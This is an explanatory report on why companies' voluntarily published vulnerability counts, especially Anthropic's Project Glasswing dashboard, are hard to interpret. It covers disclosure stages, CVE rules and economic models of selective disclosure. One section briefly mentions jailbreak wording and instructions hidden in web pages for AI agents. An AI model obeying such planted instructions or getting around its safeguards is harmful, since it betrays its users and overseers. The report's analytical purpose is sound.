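# The reliability of AI security metrics that companies share voluntarily

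## What the figures count and what would make them informative

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or an AI system that an attacker could use to cause harm. Software companies and AI developers publish figures on how many vulnerabilities they have found, how many proved real, and how many now have a fix. They mostly do so voluntarily, using their own definitions. AI models have made the search for vulnerabilities faster and cheaper, and some published counts now run into the thousands.

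Outside readers have reason to be cautious, because the company that publishes the number also decided which code to search, which suspected flaws to check and which results to release. Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Reporting bias is broader and covers any systematic gap between what happened and what people reported, intended or not. A company that withholds details until users have a fix creates such a gap for a good reason.

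### From candidate finding to installed patch

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. For example, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists on its public dashboard a flaw in libass, an open-source library that draws subtitles in video players. A malformed subtitle file can make the library read memory beyond the end of its buffer.

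A flaw reported by a tool or model begins as a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced. A crash on a strange file may give an attacker a way in, but it may also be a harmless bug or a problem the software's developers already know about. A count of candidates therefore depends heavily on how long a model ran and how readily it reported suspected flaws.

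The next step is confirmation, in which a reviewer tries to reproduce the problem and judges whether it is real. If it is, the candidate becomes a confirmed finding. In CERT/CC's scheme, the software's supplier or a coordinator validates the problem after it is reported. In Anthropic's programme, outside security firms review many findings before any report goes out, but other findings go to developers without that independent check. "Confirmed" can therefore mean that a firm working with the finder agreed the problem was real, or that the people responsible for the code did.

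Companies often summarise this step with a true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that reviewers judged real (statisticians call it precision). The rate leaves out candidates that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's version counts duplicates of known bugs as true positives, along with real bugs that the developers are unlikely to fix. Review also takes skilled people, so a low number of confirmed findings may reflect a lack of reviewers as much as a lack of flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs of reports so large that some programmes for receiving them closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

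The finder then tells the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, who decides whether and how to fix it. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately first and publishes details only after a fix or a set period. This period varies. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. Until then, its earlier 90-day deadline applies. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. These steps create reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data, which leaves the most recent months in any public dataset incomplete.

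If the maintainer agrees that the flaw is real and worth fixing, the maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch. Some maintainers release one without mentioning the flaw, which is called a silent fix. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts, advises suppliers against silent fixes. Users are less likely to install an update if they do not know that it closes a security hole. Silent fixes also leave gaps in the statistics, because neither the flaw nor its repair appears in any public record.

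A patch counts as installed once the fix is running on users' machines, which can be long after its release. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found, according to CyberScoop, that in 2025 they fully remedied only 26% of the flaws attackers were already known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. In the subtitle case, a patch to libass doesn't protect people whose video player still ships the old copy.

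### CVE records, severity and exploitation

The usual public trace of a vulnerability is a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, an entry in an international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Participation in the CVE Program is voluntary. The programme authorises suppliers, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and others to assign CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to assign a number to the authority with the most appropriate scope, which is often the supplier of the faulty product. The company with the most to lose from a record therefore often decides first whether to assign a number. However, if a flaw is already public and the authority declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must take up the question.

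Under the same rules, flaws that a developer could fix independently of one another should get separate numbers. If the authority cannot tell whether two issues are independent, it should assign a single number. Products that share the same vulnerable code also share a number. The rules leave much of this to judgement, so two careful authorities could create different numbers of records for the same batch of bugs. GitHub, the code-hosting site, has its own series of advisories, and one finding may have both a GitHub identifier and a CVE number. Some CVE numbers are only reserved or are later rejected, so counting them may not give the number of flaws.

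CVE records often include a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels CVSS scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the association of response teams that owns the scale, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone. A critical flaw in a program that no attacker can reach may pose little danger. Ratings also differ by assessor. Anthropic keeps up to three ratings for one finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. A headline about "high-severity vulnerabilities" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose rating it uses.

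Attackers do not use most known flaws. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to US federal agencies, cited a study of data going back to 2019 in which attackers had used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. With that order, CISA set up its known exploited vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known, from evidence, to have used. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a similar catalogue. In early December 2026, CISA's catalogue had 1,814 entries with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

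To enter CISA's catalogue, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not. Because a CVE number is required, a flaw that a company fixes silently and that never gets a number cannot appear in the catalogue, even if attackers used it.

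### Flaws in AI systems themselves

The discussion so far covers flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. AI systems also have vulnerabilities. For instance, a user may find wording that gets around a chatbot's safeguards, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page for an AI agent to follow. Most of the available data is about the flaws AI finds in ordinary software, and the stages above suit those flaws better.

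*Securing AI*, an early paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, listed four ways in which flaws in machine-learning systems tend to differ from software flaws. Patches often fix a flaw only partly, and they cost money or reduce performance. Some systems may be inherently vulnerable because their vendors cannot or will not patch them. A flaw may exist only in one user's adapted copy of a model. Working attacks tended to be brittle and were more useful as warnings than as threats. This last point described the attacks of its time and is now the most dated, but the other three affect how flaws are counted. If a fix lowers an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, it is unclear whether the flaw should count as patched, and if a thousand different wordings exploit one weakness, it is unclear whether to record one flaw or a thousand.

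The public list can include such flaws. The CVE rules forbid an authority to assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses artificial intelligence. But they also advise that getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique is not normally a vulnerability, and a developer could plausibly apply that to a filter that blocks harmful requests. AI developers have looked for other channels. In an older statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic proposed that developers disclose significant risks and remedies to one another, as in coordinated disclosure for software. Such reports could make models safer without giving the public anything to count. Many AI systems also run on the developer's own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once and outsiders may never learn of it.

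### Who publishes, and what people decide with the figures

AI developers publish the vulnerabilities their models have found, some of them in other people's software. Software vendors publish advisories about their own products. Security firms publish research and sometimes do their own counts of what other companies claim to have found, as VulnCheck has done with Anthropic's claims. A vendor's total covers its own code, whereas Anthropic's covers whichever open-source projects the company chose to search, so a rise in Anthropic's total may mean only that it searched more projects.

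Defenders need to know which flaws to patch first, and public vulnerability records help them more with that than company totals do. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its 2021 order with one that sets the urgency of a fix by four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. Federal agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into that class and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A missing or late record can therefore change what an agency fixes within the week.

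Customers can use these figures to choose suppliers. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a notice to US water utilities, pointed out that utilities can weigh a vendor's disclosure practice when they buy. Investors may read the same totals as evidence of a product's quality or an AI model's ability. Policymakers use them to judge how fast the threat is changing and whether to build shared institutions. In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted that the White House had launched one such institution, the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle. A company that knows its customers and investors are reading has a motive to look good, but it is not obvious whether reporting many flaws helps, because a high count advertises the tool that found them but may suggest that the vendor of the faulty product was careless.

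### The measurement chain

The stages above combine into a simple identity:

published count = existing flaws × share found × share confirmed × share published

Each share applies to the flaws left after the previous step. Suppose Company A's product has 1,000 flaws. The company finds half of them, confirms 80% of those it finds and publishes half of those it confirms. Company B's product has 400 flaws. The company finds 90% of them, and it confirms and publishes all the flaws it finds.

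| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws | 1,000 | 400 |
| Found | 500 | 360 |
| Confirmed | 400 | 360 |
| Published | 200 | 360 |
| Existing but unpublished | 800 | 40 |

Company B reports almost twice as many flaws as Company A, even though it started with fewer than half as many. A reader who takes the published counts as a measure of danger will buy from the wrong company. Every flaw that either company published is real, so the reader can make this mistake without anyone lying.

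Trends in the published count are misleading in the same way. If Company A improves its product over the next year, so that 800 flaws remain, and buys a better search tool that finds 75% of them, it will find 600, confirm 480 and publish 240. Its published count will have risen by a fifth, even though the product has a fifth fewer flaws. If Company A instead changes nothing except to publish all its confirmed findings, its count will double from 200 to 400.

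The share confirmed in this chain is easy to confuse with the true positive rate, but they measure different things. Suppose Company A's tool produces 1,000 candidates, of which 500 are real flaws and 500 are false alarms. Reviewers check 800 of them and correctly judge 400 to be real. The true positive rate is 400 out of the 800 candidates reviewed, or 50%. The share confirmed is 400 out of the 500 real flaws that the tool found, or 80%. A company can raise its true positive rate by sending reviewers only the most obvious cases, but this may well lower the share confirmed.

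The identity also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and equally likely to be published, but severe flaws may get reviewers' attention first, and companies may delay publishing embarrassing ones. It further assumes that reviewers never mistake a false alarm for a flaw or count one flaw twice. If they don't, the published count is a minimum, so Company A has at least 200 flaws and Company B at least 360. Calculating the total requires dividing the published count by all three shares. The share found is the hardest to learn because nobody has a list of the flaws that everyone missed.

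### Three tests and three uses

An informative metric should change when security changes, but not when only publication policy changes. It should allow comparison across companies or over time, which requires stable definitions and a stated denominator. Outsiders should also be able to check it. A raw published count fails the first test in the example above and usually fails the second. It can do better on the third, because anyone with the skill can check a published flaw against the code, although nobody outside the company can examine the flaws it kept back.

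How much these failures matter depends on what a reader wants to establish. It is easiest to show what a tool can do. If a model finds one serious flaw in code that experts had examined for years, that proves it can find such flaws, without any estimate of how many remain. The evidence has to come from a reviewer independent of the tool's maker. Selective disclosure does little to weaken this kind of claim, but it greatly weakens a claim about how often the tool succeeds, which requires independent review as well as the number of candidates, the amount of code searched and the effort spent.

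Showing that software is safer requires evidence of how many flaws remain, how many fixes are running on users' machines and how many attacks succeed. Finding a flaw does not remove it, and a released patch helps only those who install it. A company that searches other people's code has very little control over these outcomes. Even if users install many patches, a product can become less safe because new code brings new flaws.

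Comparing companies is the most demanding use of the data. The ratio of two companies' published counts equals the ratio of their existing flaws times the ratio of their combined shares. Company A has 2.5 times as many flaws as Company B but publishes 20% of them, against Company B's 90%, so its published count is about 0.56 times Company B's (2.5 × 20 ÷ 90, or 200 ÷ 360). The comparison is fair only if the combined shares are equal or someone can measure them. One way to bring the shares closer would be for the same outside team to search both products with the same tool and budget and publish everything it confirmed, though one product's flaws might still be harder to find.

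## What economic theory and experiments say about voluntary disclosure

In the example above, Company A published half of its confirmed flaws and withheld the rest. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, usually for sellers who know more than buyers about a product or managers who know more than investors about a firm. They began with the optimistic result that, under certain conditions, a company cannot gain by keeping quiet, because its audience will take silence as bad news. Much of the later theory explains why companies keep quiet anyway.

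### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may state that number, make a vaguer statement such as "at least six", or say nothing, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it. Buyers therefore pay only for the smallest number consistent with the statement, and the seller does best to reveal the true number.

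The same thing happens step by step when there are many firms, in a process economists call unravelling. Suppose firms' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every firm knows its own score. If no firm publishes, readers assume each one scores the average, 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, the rest average 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average of the remaining firms drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a firm with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

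This process cannot stop partway. Let T be the score that readers assign to a silent firm. Firms with scores above T publish, so the silent firms have scores between 0 and T, with an average of T/2. Readers are right about them only if T = T/2, which means T = 0. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove that the same holds for any continuous spread of scores over a finite range, because the average of all scores up to T is always lower than T.

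In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached this result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman could also stay silent if buyers ignored everything he said, since he would then have no reason to say anything useful. Milgrom set that outcome aside as unnatural because a buyer who received a precise and true report would want to act on it.

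### Whether vulnerability counts meet the conditions

Unravelling requires disclosure to be free. Adding a number to a web page costs almost nothing, but someone has to review the candidate findings behind it, and publishing the details of an unpatched flaw may help attackers.

The audience must also be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Outsiders can similarly test a published flaw that comes with working demonstration code, but a company's claim to have found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities is hard to verify until the company says who rated them and releases the reports.

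A harder condition to meet is that readers can tell when a company is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his proof can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." No outsider can verify that about a company's vulnerabilities. Milgrom also considered a case in which the buyer can absorb only a few of many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that none of the omitted facts is better than the worst one reported. Readers of a press release with ten impressive findings would be wise to make the same assumption about any findings it leaves out.

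Finally, everyone has to agree on which figures are good news. Grossman ranked products by what buyers would pay and assumed that all buyers were alike. Milgrom's definition is more exact. One observation is more favourable than another if it makes high quality more probable in the reader's eyes, whatever the reader believed beforehand. For any two levels of quality, this means that the ratio

probability of the observation if quality is high ÷ probability of the observation if quality is low

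must be larger for the more favourable observation.

Vulnerability counts can easily fail this test. Suppose careful vendors ship products with 100 flaws and find 90 of them. Careless vendors ship products with 200 flaws, and some search hard and find 150, while others barely search and find 10. Here 90 is the best figure a vendor can report, and both 150 and 10 are bad news. A reader who knew these habits could still rank the vendors, but others might buy from the vendor that reports 10. Milgrom's example of good news was a system that runs for a period without failing, but a period without reported flaws is good news only if somebody was looking for them.

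Audiences may also disagree about whether a high count of flaws is good or bad. A high count makes the tool that found the flaws look effective, so unravelling gives the tool's developer a reason to publish. But the vendor of the faulty code may impress security specialists with its thoroughness and alarm ordinary customers. If the vendor cannot predict which reaction will dominate, readers have no single worst number to assume when it stays silent, and the pressure to publish weakens.

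### When publishing has a cost

In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, disclosure costs the firm a fixed amount c, perhaps for producing and checking the figure or because competitors can use it. Smith gives the condition for the firm that is exactly indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

T − c = average score of firms below T

With scores evenly spread from 0 to 100, the right-hand side is T/2, so T = 2c. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, firms below 20 stay silent and readers rate them at 10, their average score. A firm that scores exactly 20 gets 10 whether it publishes (20 minus the cost of 10) or stays silent. If the cost reaches 50 points, no firm publishes.

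The cost of publishing can fall over time. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a presentation on the model, that the disclosure threshold falls with it, which could explain why some firms report their figures late. This fits coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which details become much less dangerous to publish once users have a patch. Until then, readers cannot easily tell whether a company that cites users' safety is protecting them or delaying bad news.

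Smith mentions the common criticism that the model assumes the same disclosure cost for every firm. In security, the cost probably varies. A company with many unpatched flaws has more to fear from attackers if it publishes, so the cost is likely to be highest for the companies that already had the least to gain.

In this model, firms as a group would be better off if they could all commit to never publishing. Readers' estimates are correct on average whatever firms do, so publishing raises some firms' ratings and lowers others' without changing the average. With a publishing cost of 10 points, four-fifths of firms publish and the average rating remains 50. The public may still benefit, for instance if customers choose safer products, but the firms do not take that into account.

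### When readers do not know whether a figure exists

Managers sometimes withhold information even when disclosing it would not harm the firm's business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave examples such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. He explained that a manager may not have the information and, if so, cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the same uncertainty. Managers can keep some bad news hidden because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information.

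Suppose that a share p of firms has no figure and that the others know their scores, which are again evenly spread from 0 to 100. Firms without a figure have to stay silent, and they average 50. Informed firms stay silent if their score is below some threshold T. They make up (1 − p) × T/100 of all firms and average T/2. Readers give every silent firm the average score of the whole silent group, and a firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between that rating and its own score:

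T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

Writing t for T/100 and multiplying out gives

(1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0

which rearranges to t² = p(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = √p × (1 − t), and therefore

T = 100 × √p/(1 + √p)

If a quarter of firms have no figure, √p is 0.5 and the threshold is 33.3. Firms with a figure below 33.3 stay silent, so the published scores run from 33.3 to 100 and average 66.7, while the true average is 50. Half of all firms are silent, 25% because they have no figure and 25% because they are hiding a poor one. In general, the silent share equals √p.

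| Firms with no figure (p) | Threshold T | All firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding a figure | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% | 54.5 |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% | 80% | 58.3 |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% | 66.7 |
| 64% | 44.4 | 80% | 20% | 72.2 |

When a few firms have no figure to publish, many others can conceal theirs. If only 1% of firms have no figure, another 9% withhold theirs and pass as firms without one. The average published score also rises when fewer firms measure their security. If the share without a figure rose from 4% to 25%, the published average would improve by more than eight points with no change in security.

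In this model, the threshold is always below the true average, so firms never hide above-average results. Smith also shows that when scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure does not depend on their average or spread, and the formula above has the same property. An industry could therefore become much safer without any change in the share of its firms that publish.

In this model, a regulator could make silence suspicious again without compelling publication. If it required every company to keep a count, and readers knew this, p would fall towards zero. The model assumes that companies lack information by chance, but a real company can choose not to commission a test whose result it might have to explain.

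Smith recommends the cost model when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model when investors cannot tell whether they do, as with biotechnology firms whose trial results arrive at unknown times. A company that already runs a public dashboard clearly has figures, so the cost model better explains what it leaves out. Dye's model fits AI developers better when outsiders don't know whether a developer has tested its own system against a particular attack, which is often the case.

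### Whether readers are sceptical enough

All of these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory with a simple two-player game. The sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and the receiver then acted on the disclosure or on its absence. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs, to compare what senders expected with what receivers did.

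Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than playing carelessly.

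A small change to the earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every firm has a figure and publishing is free, but a share n of readers rates any silent firm as average. If firms care about their average rating, the threshold satisfies

T = n × 50 + (1 − n) × T/2

so T = 100n/(1 + n). If a quarter of readers are this trusting, T is 20 and a fifth of firms stay silent. The sceptical readers correctly rate those firms at 10 on average, while the trusting ones rate them at 50. The trusting readers bear the cost of the mistake, because they overrate the worst firms by 40 points.

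Professional software buyers may well be more sceptical than participants in an experiment, but they rarely get feedback that could correct their mistakes. A customer who trusts a vendor that doesn't disclose its metrics may never learn what the vendor knew, and if a breach follows, it may be unrelated to what the vendor withheld.

### Sharing information with other firms

Companies also share security information privately with one another, often through industry bodies that the US government has encouraged. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. In the model, when one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

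Suppose that each of two firms would spend $100,000 on security if it worked alone, and that both agree to share half of what they learn. In the simplest version of the model, each dollar one firm spends replaces 50 cents of the other's spending. Each firm can then spend about $66,700, a third less, and be as secure as before, because it receives another $33,300 worth of protection from its partner.

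The agreement does not hold without enforcement. If the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second firm gets no help and goes back to spending $100,000. The first firm then receives $50,000 worth of protection and spends only $50,000 itself. Sharing cost the first firm nothing directly, but it gains by stopping because the second firm, without help, spends more and so produces more for the first to use. The second firm has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each goes back to spending $100,000. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing.

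Sharing does not always improve security, even when an outside body can enforce it. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units in response to its partner's help, and its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than its expected losses increase. One proposed remedy for free riding is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. This would give each member a reason to care about the others' security, but the body running the scheme would need to verify losses and know how spending affects each member's risk.

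Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful because their model includes customers. Two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing may reassure customers and so increase demand for both firms' products, but it may also drive customers away if news of a firm's breaches leaks out. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a security company that cut its ties with CERT/CC in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability information to third parties.

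If the effect on demand is positive, firms share some information but not all of it, because the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain. If the effect is negative, they share nothing. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, partly because sharing softens price competition, and larger firms share more because they gain on more sales. Sharing by one firm also leads the other to share and invest more, the opposite of the cutback in Gordon and colleagues' basic case. The two models differ mainly in whether customers notice and reward the effort, which probably varies by industry.

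Both models concern information that another firm can use, such as how attackers got in and what stopped them. A published total gives other firms almost nothing to act on, so it makes them little safer, but the company that publishes it can still suffer the embarrassment that Gal-Or and Ghose describe.

### When a figure becomes a target

Rewards can change the figure a company reports, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Goodhart's law holds that a statistic tends to stop indicating what it used to once people use it as a means of control. Einhorn and Ziv (2007) make a related point about accounting in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities*. They argue that because accounts capture some of a firm's activities better than others, how the firm operates is linked to what it chooses to disclose.

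If a security team needs two hours to find and document a minor flaw and 20 hours for a serious one, it can report 50 minor flaws or five serious ones in 100 hours. If its manager rewards the total number of flaws reported, the team will report the 50 minor ones. Every report may be accurate, but the total no longer indicates how much danger the team has removed.

The team can also raise the total without finding anything new. Suppose a program fails to check the length of its input, and attackers can reach the error through four file formats. A finder whose bonus depends on the count would prefer to file four reports, while a vendor that wants to look careful would prefer to record one. The CVE rules favour assigning one number if a single repair fixes everything, but if the vendor patches each format separately, it can justify four. With 30 errors of this kind, the count could be 30 or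 120 for the same code.

Companies can skew other figures too. A company that wants to report more high-severity findings can rate borderline cases as high-severity. If customers reward short repair times, it can start measuring late or release a hasty patch that only partly works. A company under pressure to report few flaws can search less or fix them without disclosing them. Its product will then appear to improve, even though the flaws nobody looked for remain.

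These incentives do not show that any particular company behaves this way, but they suggest which figures will be hardest to inflate. A company can easily raise its count of candidate findings because its own tool produces them. A count of patched flaws is harder to inflate because independent maintainers have to accept and fix each one. Even so, a company can raise that count by pursuing easy flaws instead of important ones.

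### Reputation, repeated reporting and later checks

Companies that expect to stay in business have more reason to be honest than companies making a single sale. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high to protect the profit they earn on every future sale. The same reasoning can apply to security figures. Suppose that an inflated figure would win a company $10 million in extra business, and that exposure would cost it $4 million a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, inflating the figure pays only if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

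A company with a long future and many repeat customers therefore has more reason to be careful than a start-up seeking a single round of investment. The chance of exposure also matters a great deal. If it is only 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, and the risk to its reputation gives the company little reason to be careful.

Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that firms issue pessimistic forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Managers may volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. But concern for reputation can also lead a company to conceal bad news, as some do with cyberattacks.

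Regular reporting also helps. Once a company has published a count every quarter for two years, readers know that it has the figure, so it can no longer skip a quarter and plausibly claim not to know the number. In Dye's model, p is close to zero for that company. This scrutiny may discourage some companies from starting a series, especially if they expect their results to get worse.

Later checks make misreporting more likely to be exposed. Once users have a patch, a company can publish the details of a flaw for anyone to test. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a report (a hash commitment) in advance, to prove later that it already had the report. Both methods work well against invented or exaggerated findings, but they do much less about findings the company never mentions. If somebody else later discovers such a flaw, the company can say its own search missed it, and outsiders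 usually cannot prove otherwise.

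## One company's published figures and the outside recounts

Anthropic publishes counts for most of the stages between a candidate finding and a patch, so outsiders can trace its figures in more detail than a headline total would allow. The figures come from Project Glasswing, a programme it launched on 7 April 2026 around a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) described the model as able to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. The programme had about 50 partners at first. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported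 its expansion in June.

Partners search their own products and tell Anthropic how much they find. Anthropic itself also scans open-source software, and its public dashboard covers only that work.

Before the dashboard existed, outsiders had very little information. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and described three of them. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Malcolm (2026) pointed out that none of the three seemed to have a CVE number and that two did not appear in any release of the software. Malcolm could not tell whether the maintainers had thought the flaws unimportant, or whether the rest of the vulnerabilities also lacked CVE numbers.

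### The stages on the dashboard

Anthropic opened the dashboard on 22 May 2026. The dashboard's 2 November update was probably still the latest on 30 November, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated the same totals that day.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by external security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
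| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories (CVE and GitHub) | 88 | 733 |

Findings reach maintainers either directly or after review by one of six outside firms, so the rows are not successive stages of a single process. By November, 63% of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities had gone to maintainers directly, which means most of them are not among the 6,009 that the firms confirmed. Anthropic had sent only 1,862 findings as reviewed reports, leaving more than 4,000 that the firms had confirmed but Anthropic had not reported by that route. Some of those repeat known bugs, and others are still waiting to be reported.

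Several labels are easy to misread. Anthropic calls a vulnerability "disclosed" once it has told the maintainer, usually in private. A report is "acknowledged" if the maintainer responds, even to reject it. The share of reports acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

Some definitions also changed between the two dates. In May, Anthropic counted only bugs found by Mythos Preview, whereas the November totals include bugs found by other Claude models. The May count of 88 advisories covered only patched flaws. By November, Anthropic was counting every identifier issued for a finding, patched or not, so the rise from 88 to 733 exaggerates the growth. Anthropic also counted some flaws twice in the 733, because it added 230 CVE records to 503 GitHub advisories. At least four findings have two CVE numbers each, including a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an ordinary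 user take full control of the machine.

The wording about direct reports also changed. In May, the dashboard described them as sent at the maintainers' request. The November version lists such requests as only one of the circumstances in which Anthropic skips independent review.

### What the true positive rate covers

The firms reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them, which gives the 94.2% rate. The rate does not cover the other 31,590 candidates.

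Anthropic gave priority to reviewing findings that its model rated high or critical, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, Mythos Preview had given 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates one of those ratings, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. Anthropic's own staff did a small number of these reviews. The dashboard lists 1,900 reviews in total, so about 92% of reviews went to the 27% of candidates that the model considered most serious. Reviewers had looked at fewer than 1% of the rest.

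Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that Echo, a software supply chain company, thought the 90.8% in the May figures might describe only the best candidates. This is plausible, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. Reviewers judged 1,587 of the 1,752 severe candidates (90.6%) to be real. Subtracting these from the dashboard totals leaves roughly 148 lower-rated candidates, of which about 139 were judged real. That is a slightly higher share, but there were few lower-rated candidates and Anthropic has not explained how it picked them.

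The rate also depends on a generous definition of success, which includes known bugs and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic says it has to calculate the rate from the firms' judgments, which may be wrong in either direction, because it learns the maintainer's opinion only after sending the report. It therefore warns readers to treat the number of true positives as only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to change.

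The rate rose between May and November, when the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%. The reason for the rise is unclear. The models may have become more accurate, Anthropic may have become better at choosing which findings to send for review, or the mix of models or projects may have changed.

### How many flaws have patches

Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" to mean that a patch has landed since the report was sent. Programmers usually say a patch has landed when the maintainer has added it to the project's code, which may happen weeks before users can get a new version. The dashboard, however, describes these as fixes that maintainers have created and released. Anthropic warns that it doesn't know how many users have installed them. A fix may also be counted even if Anthropic's report didn't prompt it, since another researcher may have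 reported the same flaw.

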